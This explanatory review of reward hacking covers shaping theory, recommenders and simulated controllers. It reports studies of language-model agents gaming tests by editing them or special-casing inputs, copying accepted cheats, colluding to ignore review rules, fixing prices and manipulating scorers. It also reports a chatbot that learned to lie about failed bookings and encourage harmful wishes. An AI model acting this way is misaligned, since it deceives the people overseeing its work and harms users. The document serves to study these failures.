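With the potential-based reward, the team earns the same bonus for each hit but loses it all when the shield recovers. Brown University (2024) teaches the general rule that in undiscounted tasks, the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero.

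The details matter. If the potential doesn't drop to zero when the battle ends, a team that finishes with the enemy's shield down keeps the 30 points, and the shaping reward once again favours one ending over another. The shaping reward and the agent also have to use the same γ. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.95 per step but the designer calculates the shaping reward with γ = 1. If each event in the table takes one step, a cycle is worth

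10 + (0.95 × 10) + (0.95² × 10) − (0.95³ × 30) ≈ 2.80

and farming pays again, because the penalty arrives last and counts for less. With γ = 0.95 in both places, the total goes back to zero. *SAT-MARL* (2020) trained groups of agents with exactly this mismatch and found that it made a negligible difference in practice, so a broken guarantee doesn't always lead to an exploit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have the potential-based form, there are environments in which it makes a worse policy earn the most reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics. A different kind of bonus may therefore be safe in a particular game, but the designer has to show that it is.

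Rewarding a useful step as if it were valuable in itself can produce a bad policy even when the bonus is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or try to move on to the final one, which is worth far more. If the proxy gives even a little reward for being at the intermediate goal, staying there can yield the highest average proxy reward. Rewarding each hit on a shield has the same flaw. A potential-based reward gives credit for reaching the intermediate goal but not for staying there or returning to it repeatedly.

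Potential-based shaping protects only against exploits that the shaping itself would introduce. With such shaping, the StarCraft agents' other trick, handing the battle over to the game's own program, would have kept the same advantage in reward over the alternatives.

### Shaping several agents

When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, because what works for one depends on what the others do. Researchers usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged because, if the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent is in an ordinary single-agent environment, and shaping changes all its returns by the same amount. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic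 Games* for games with any number of players and any mix of shared and conflicting interests. They also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of some games.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent can choose a safe option, which gives a reward of 9. Otherwise, both agents choose between two actions, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The safe option and the two ways of matching are all equilibria.

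Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of several rewards. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72 percent of the time. When the potentials were higher on the way to matching, they always learned to match. When the potentials were higher on the way to a mismatch, they learned neither to match nor to mismatch, and settled on the safe option, an equilibrium of the original game.

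The researchers then tried a non-potential-based bonus of 30 for arriving at a mismatch. This turned the loss of 10 into a gain of 20, and the agents learned to mismatch. So a badly chosen bonus of this kind can create a new poor equilibrium, whereas a badly chosen potential can lead agents to one that already exists.

Sometimes a designer wants a new equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent then gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the other agent chooses, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Summing the rewards changes the game, however, so the guarantees for potential-based shaping don't apply.

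### When the reward leaves something out

If a reward is hackable, its score can rise while the outcome gets worse, but hackability doesn't measure how much worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses how much worse the outcome gets in a narrower class of problems. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. The system's proxy depends on only some of these attributes, and the system keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

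They illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Because users' attention and the interface's space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The table follows one possible path through this model. Its values are invented and can't be negative, and their squares add up to 100 at every stage.

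| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every stage. True utility also rises at first, because the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement quality. After the midpoint, the losses outweigh the gains and true utility falls, but the system continues because the proxy is still rising. A company that checked the results only in the first half would conclude that the proxy worked well.

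The loss in this example is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the omitted attributes can fall much further. It requires that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when benefits and costs add up across attributes and the benefit of each further increase in an attribute shrinks towards zero relative to the resources it uses. Under this condition, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility below any given level, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. A better optimization algorithm doesn't help, because it would still be optimizing the same proxy.

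This result is likely to apply to human welfare for several reasons. Revenue is easy to measure, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, so designers are likely to leave it out of the reward. Well-being also competes with what they do measure, because an hour spent watching videos is an hour not spent sleeping or seeing friends. Each extra hour of viewing adds less benefit, while the harm from lost sleep can become severe long before a person stops sleeping entirely.

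The theorem assumes that the system optimizes its proxy fully, that the proxy never changes and that people's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't establish that any existing recommender has reached this point. A real system may stop well short of the maximum, and its users can leave. If it starts out wasting resources, it may also improve everything at once for a while. Skalse and colleagues point out that their own result needs no assumption about shrinking benefits, although it doesn't show how large the loss is.

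Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the setup can prevent the damage. The first is to stop the system from affecting any attribute outside the proxy. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has written down.

The second is to update the proxy regularly. At each stage, the designers choose the attributes that produce the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute with value x produces 1/(2x). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for well-being, so the proxy should include revenue. Midway, it is 1/10 for every attribute, and the designers should stop. If they overshoot, they should replace revenue with well-being in the proxy.

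This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and if the designers can still change the proxy. If the system might sacrifice a lot of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately. Combining regular updates with protection for the attributes outside the proxy leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but it requires everything each method needs on its own.

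### When the opponents keep changing

Most of these guarantees apply to a fixed environment, but agents that learn together don't have one. As Devlin and Kudenko explain, the same action in the same situation can lead to a different result later in training because another agent has changed its policy. That policy change also affects which states an agent visits, and therefore how much each part of its reward matters.

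Suppose a reward contains one mistake. It adds 3 when an agent reaches a particular spot in the arena, but the designers would subtract 3. Policy A never goes near the spot. Policy B would go there, but its current opponents block the way. When later opponents move elsewhere, B reaches the spot once per game.

| Opponents | A: proxy | A: true reward | B: proxy | B: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
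| Today's | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Tomorrow's | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Against the current opponents, A scores higher than B by the same margin on both the proxy and the true reward, so a test reveals no problem. Against future opponents, switching from A to B raises the proxy by 2 and lowers the true reward by 4, even though the reward, the simulator and both policies have not changed since the designers tested them. Box surfing became valuable in the same way, after the hiders changed their defence.

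In any complicated game, opponents might learn far too many policies for designers to test the reward against each one. Testing against a varied selection is more practical, but it can miss the one behaviour that makes an exploit possible.

Learned rewards run into the same difficulty. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a shaping reward to rank records of play in the same order as the original reward. They prove that, in an environment without randomness, a shaping reward that matches the original ranking of every possible record preserves each agent's best responses to fixed opponents, and therefore the game's equilibria. In practice, the records used for comparison keep changing as the agents learn. In a grid navigation task with several agents, they found that agents that explored too little could fall into repetitive cycles, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration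 reduced the problem.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* identifies a class of games in which agents that each follow a standard learning method independently are sure to reach an equilibrium reasonably quickly. Games where all the agents share one reward usually qualify, as do games where each agent's reward is a shared part plus a part that depends only on its own action. In these games, designers can concentrate their tests on the agents' final policies. But the agents reach an equilibrium of the reward as written, so those policies may still exploit its flaws.

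Competition can also expose flaws early. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, on how self-play constantly tries new strategies and builds on whatever works. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own. A search this thorough will find many flaws that designers would have missed, and it will do so in a simulator, where they do no harm. In hide-and-seek, for example, training revealed flaws in the arena before anyone used it for anything else.

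How reassuring this is depends on who would gain from finding the flaw. Competing agents learn whatever helps them beat their current opponents, so they can miss a mistake that both sides share, as probably happened with KataGo's rings. Cooperation offers even less protection. Every member of a StarCraft team gained from farming shields, so none had an incentive to stop it.

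## Groups of language-model agents

Language models also work in teams, often writing and checking code together. They can read their instructions and have seen enough human writing to know what a test is for, whereas the StarCraft agents had no way to know that nobody wanted them to keep shooting at the same shield. Language models sometimes cheat anyway, and in a group they can also see how other agents got their work accepted.

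### Cheating by models that know the rule

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, a test might require a function that recognizes prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated.

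OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks in one realistic set. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Letting models hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate to 9 percent, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test, although both prompts told it not to modify the tests. These rates describe models from 2025, but the effect of wording is still relevant.

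In other kinds of work, models also break rules they have clearly read. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend suppliers for a company. A regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. The models mentioned the regulation in their explanations for 96 percent of the 6,743 recommendations that broke it. News about other companies also affected the models. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time when the fine was small and inspections were unlikely, but 92 percent of the time when the prompt added that another company had been fined.

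### One accepted cheat in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies groups of agents using tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a coding problem with one faulty test and a rule against bypassing tests or writing special code for the tests' inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. In team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

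When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In the first round, 33 percent of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated, although the shared file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. A further experiment traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. So agents cheated more in the first round because they knew what the automatic check would accept, not because they were in a team. The rule against cheating hadn't changed.

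The file mattered in later rounds. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a file containing only honest work is more likely when the problem is hard to cheat on. Another experiment avoids this difficulty because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

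| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid compares this to how people follow others in a group, especially when the group approves. But much of the effect occurs without a teammate. All 84 agents repeated the accepted cheat when the file presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still did when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Whoever wrote it, an accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and evidence that the method will pass.

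### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it, so approval was not all that mattered. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated.

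Warnings from honest agents worked well when the file did not label the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. When the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent who cheated after the same warning without the label. Vaid recommends getting warnings to the team before the system accepts any work. The experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because it varied the label rather than the timing.

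The warning's placement also mattered. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared file made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it.

### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far a cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code.

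In networks working on one of the two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Vaid chose where the planted cheater sat but did not control which agents later had cheating neighbours, so this comparison is less direct evidence than the experiments with planted files.

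On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also contained planted cheaters. The evidence for spread through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. Cheating spread somewhat further when neighbours were scattered at random (34 percent) than when they formed tight clusters (26 percent), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs, by contrast, spread further in clustered networks.

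Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbour had. One reason may be that they saw honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest agents fail the faulty test, compared with none when the file was empty. Similar agents can also arrive at the same idea independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 of which chose the same name for their branch of the code. If one agent in such a group finds a loophole, others may find it without copying.

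The study has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and 16,129 of the 20,111 agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

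### How copying differs from self-play

A cheat spread among Vaid's agents because one agent's code became part of the text that another agent read. The hide-and-seek agents in *AgentGarten* learned from their playbooks in a similar way. The weights of Vaid's agents stayed fixed, whereas in self-play a strategy spreads through changes to the network's weights.

Copying can therefore spread a strategy much faster than reinforcement learning. Each new strategy in the original hide-and-seek experiment took millions of games to emerge, whereas a cheat in a shared file can change what most of a team does in the next round. A cheat can also spread after it has been rejected, because it stays in the file as a working example, whereas reinforcement learning would make an attempt less likely if it earned less than the alternatives. Unlike box surfing, a cheat by one member of a coding team provokes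 no defence, because it takes nothing from the other members.

Changes that exist only in text are also easier to undo. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started the first problem with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

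### When training produces the first hack

Training and copying can also work together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four small open models on documents describing how testing software works. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing tests in a testing setup that a program could manipulate. All four learned to make failing code appear to pass. The researchers confirmed each hack by checking that the code contained a known trick and failed a stricter test.

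They took two of the trained models and showed their passing code from other tasks to models that hadn't been through this training. The table gives the share of new submissions that were hacks after a model had seen ten examples:

| Model shown the code | Code from the Qwen model | Code from the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
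| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model's hacks probably spread more easily than the Gemma model's because they looked like ordinary testing files. The Gemma model's hacks ended the test run early, which has no obvious connection with solving a problem. Models that had only read the documents, or only gone through the reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing.

Hu and colleagues also removed the original source and let untrained agents pass code to each other. They derived a condition for the hack to grow along such a chain. Suppose a small share x of the passing code consists of hacks, and each agent sees k examples. The chance that one of those examples is a hack is about kx. If θ is the chance that an agent copies a hack after seeing one, each attempt produces about kxθ new hacks. If u is the share of attempts that pass without any hacked examples, the next share of hacks is roughly

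kxθ / u = (kθ / u) × x

so hacks become more common if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With invented values of k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an easy task where u = 0.8 gives 0.625, and the hack fades. On a hard task where u = 0.25, the result is 2, so the share of hacks roughly doubles at each step while it is small. Being better at the task therefore protects a group, because more honest solutions are available to copy.

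The chance of copying can rise along the chain, although the formula assumes it stays fixed. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks spread more as agents passed them on, and comments justifying them became more common and more persuasive.

Hacks could also spread through plans written in plain language. When the Qwen model wrote plans for other agents to implement, every model tested as the programmer produced some hacks. In another experiment, an agent assigning work could see which programmers had passed the tests before. Several models in this role chose the reward-hacking programmer more often than its honest counterpart. Choosing it more often would give the rest of the team more hacked code to copy.

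Having a second agent review the code blocked most hacks. But most reviewers approved more hacks when told that the code had passed the tests, and the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Conflicting results for particular models

The two studies differ on which companies' models are most likely to copy. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Hu and colleagues found heavy copying by Claude Opus 4.7 and almost none by GPT-5.5. The studies tested different versions, and versions within a family differ a lot, as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 do.

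The tasks also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and couldn't pass honestly. In the other study, an honest solution could pass, so a capable programmer had less need for a hack. Vaid's agents could also run the tests before submitting and see their correct code fail. When Hu and colleagues returned test failures and let models try again, GPT-5.5, given the same ten examples from the Qwen model, produced a hack in 24.9 percent of the cases where its first attempt had failed. A test of only first attempts may therefore miss copying that happens after a failure. A ranking of models from either study may not hold on other tasks.

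### Collusion between agents

The coding agents copied each other without needing to cooperate. In collusion, agents act together against the rules or goals of the people they work for. In 2026, Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced a game to study how collusion can start. Two agents each inspect a piece of code and then approve or reject the other's inspection. The rules let an agent approve only if it has received the other's complete work log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but messages can contain only 200, so the agents can obey the rules only by rejecting every inspection. But they earn points for correctly judging whether the other did its job, and the correct judgment is usually to approve.

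According to Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, Shi and colleagues found that pairs colluded in 94 percent of runs across ten models. Some agents openly agreed to ignore the rule, and others relaxed it privately. Cahyono then took pairs that had already begun approving each other's work and changed one condition at a time. The table shows how often both agents still approved:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
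|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Agents learned that points had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A new agent replaced one partner, and points stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lost their memory, and points stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received points never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, though not to maintain it. Replacing one partner stopped joint approval because the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still gave improper approvals in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. If the points continued, the newcomer often learned to give improper approvals too. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten rounds, so the figures may overstate how persistent collusion usually is.

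"Collusion" is a harsh word for these pairs. The agents could not satisfy the rule, and Cahyono considers it reasonable that they started accepting summaries. They had not stopped checking work, though. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the full logs and approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The simplest remedy was to fix the conflict between the rule and the reward, as designers would fix an exploited score.

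Evidence that agents collude without any such conflict is weaker. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel without telling them to favour themselves. In 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than it had without the channel. If the channel had no effect, chance would produce an increase in about half the models. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more room to communicate. When the researchers told pairs to pursue their own benefit, some used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't carry it out.

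Outside such experiments, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and worked together to manipulate the system scoring them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

Collusion between sellers can directly affect people outside the group, because customers pay higher prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list.

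The number of sellers can greatly affect prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model sellers charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price when they valued future profits highly. Three such sellers charged 36 percent more, four charged 11 percent more and five only 3 percent more. Coordination also failed when language models faced sellers that used a simpler learning algorithm, because those sellers couldn't interpret the price signals. Both experiments simulated the market, so neither shows how real customers would respond.

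## Simulations of controllers acting on people

Researchers who study what a controller might learn to do to people usually start with simulated people, which puts no one at risk. They have trained programs to influence simulated drivers, patients, taxpayers, voters and chatbot users. Much of this work bears on an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

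### Russell's argument

Russell's example is a social media algorithm that earns reward when users click. He argued that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. Predictable users click more reliably, he argued, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes this passage and calls the claim "bold and surprising". *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another sentence from Russell's book, which treats the user's mind as part of the environment that the algorithm learns to modify.

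The argument has five steps:

1. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward, whatever happens in between.
2. When a system acts on people, its reward depends on what they click, buy or approve, which in turn depends on their beliefs, tastes and habits.
3. The system's actions can change those beliefs, tastes and habits.
4. Some beliefs, tastes and habits earn the system more reward than others.
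5. Changing a person can therefore raise the reward, and training can discover how.

The boat in the lagoon and the hide-and-seek agents are good evidence for the first step, but not for the third and fourth, which are claims about people. The conclusion also assumes that the reward covers a long enough period to include the gains from changing a person, and that the system tries enough different things to find a sequence that changes people. It further assumes that what the system can show people is able to change them, and that changing them gains more reward than it loses.

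If extreme posts attract more clicks on the day they appear, a recommender would show them even if nobody's views ever changed. A feed full of extreme posts therefore isn't enough to prove that a recommender is changing people for profit.

### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient. The simulated people react to the controller according to fixed rules, so their tastes and beliefs can't change. The experiments test only whether a controller will learn a harmful way to get reward by influencing how people behave.

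In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The program controls a few of the cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and all of them slow to 28 if one more car joins:

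merging: (21 × 28) / 21 = 28

stopping: (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6

The average speed is higher when one car goes nowhere, although its passengers never arrive.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies, including two in an Atari game, and varied the size of the network. They checked whether larger networks did worse on the true objective, and whether the decline was sudden:

| Simulation | Proxies | Worse true result | Sudden decline |
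|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Like box surfing, the sudden declines are a problem for testing because weaker agents show no sign of them. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

Two of the failures are less clear than the blocked ramp. One is in the epidemic simulation, where the controller sets the severity of social distancing rules and the proxy counts health and the economy but leaves out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest. A public health official might call it a success. No unrest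 occurs in the simulation, where political cost is a number the researchers chose.

In the glucose simulation, the proxy rewarded reducing the patient's medical risk. Larger networks reduced it further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the result from the point of view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money unless it takes more than about 4,200 extra units. By this measure, the larger networks' treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* later reversed the two objectives in a glucose simulation, treating health as the true objective and saving money on insulin as the flawed proxy. Whether the same treatment counts as reward hacking therefore depends on whose objective the researchers adopt.

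### Taxpayers who learn

Real people change their behaviour when a controller changes its rules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reproduced this by training simulated workers and a tax planner together. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each worker's reward rises with money and falls with labour. The planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's reward is social welfare. In one version, this is the workers' average well-being, with poorer workers counted more. In another, it is equality multiplied by productivity.

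High earners learned to game the tax schedule. Instead of earning a steady income, they concentrated their earnings in some years so that more of the money fell into brackets with low rates. This works only if rates fall somewhere as income rises, as an invented example with two brackets shows:

| Tax rates | Tax on 100 coins in each of two years | Tax on 200 coins in one year and none in the other |
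|---|---|---|
| 60% up to 100 coins, 20% above | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 20% up to 100 coins, 60% above | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 60 = 80 |

Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the next higher brackets more lightly, which made the gaming possible.

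The planner still did better than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four workers, its taxes raised the first measure of welfare by 8 percent and the second by 12 percent. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. One reason is that the formula relies on an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and the usual way of calculating it from the workers' records gave 0.87, while the formula worked best with a value of about 3. The estimate was off largely because the calculation left out how workers affect each other through trade. Records of how people behaved under one policy may not accurately predict how they will react to another.

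In this experiment, the simulated workers exploited the planner. A fixed formula defined what the workers wanted, so the planner could influence their behavior but not their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, the workers could not move abroad or hide their income. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use as real policy, though an earlier version of the project included tests of its taxes on human players.

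### A recommender that polarizes its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested Russell's argument more directly by giving simulated users preferences that a recommender could change. In the paper, a recommender counts as exploiting user tampering only if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences. This excludes a recommender that shows extreme posts only because they were popular from the start.

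In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this idea from research showing that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

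The recommender learned through Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. With left-wing users, it began by showing mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter of the session, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although users clicked on few of them. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same pattern with users who were not part of its training. Under the rule, it could gain nothing by polarizing the centrist user, and it mostly showed that user centrist articles.

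A short calculation shows why the second phase can pay. Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40 to 75 percent:

left-wing articles throughout: 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks

ten right-wing, then twenty left-wing: (10 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.75) = 16 clicks

The recommender gives up three clicks during the first ten articles and gains seven during the last twenty. In a session of 18 articles, the same plan would get only 7 clicks, compared with 7.2 without it.

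The advantage may have been small. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the trained recommender earned about the same total as a crude program that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. They find it worrying that training still led to polarization in every run. But the crude program also polarized users, by accident, because it showed them some opposing articles during its random phase. So we can't tell from this comparison how many clicks a recommender would lose by avoiding polarization altogether.

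### Do short-sighted recommenders shift preferences?

Many recommenders have traditionally optimized only for the next click. Critics of Russell's argument can say that such systems have no incentive to change anyone, because later clicks don't count toward their objective.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, reply that a system can change people even when it has no incentive to. In their simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and every user starts near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so they are easier to keep engaged. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see.

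A recommender trained on long-term engagement moved users' preferences far from where they started and into one small region. A short-sighted recommender, which chose only items that users would like at the time, moved preferences the same way but much less. Seeing those items changed what users expected and therefore what they came to like. The long-term recommender earned more engagement, 7.49 compared with 5.71 over a session.

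This reply shows that short-sighted systems can do harm, but part of Russell's argument still holds. Short-sighted training doesn't favour changes in people for the later reward they bring, so there is less reason to expect it to find the changes that would bring the most reward. It may still produce harmful changes as a by-product.

A system can also gain a more predictable audience without changing anyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues in which a recommender does better by attracting more of the users who are easiest to serve. Data showing that a platform's users have become more extreme on average would fit both this explanation and Russell's.

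### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

A chatbot can get a good rating within a single reply, so it doesn't need a long horizon to benefit from misleading someone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

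| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of a failed booking | To lie that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making that choice and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

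The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

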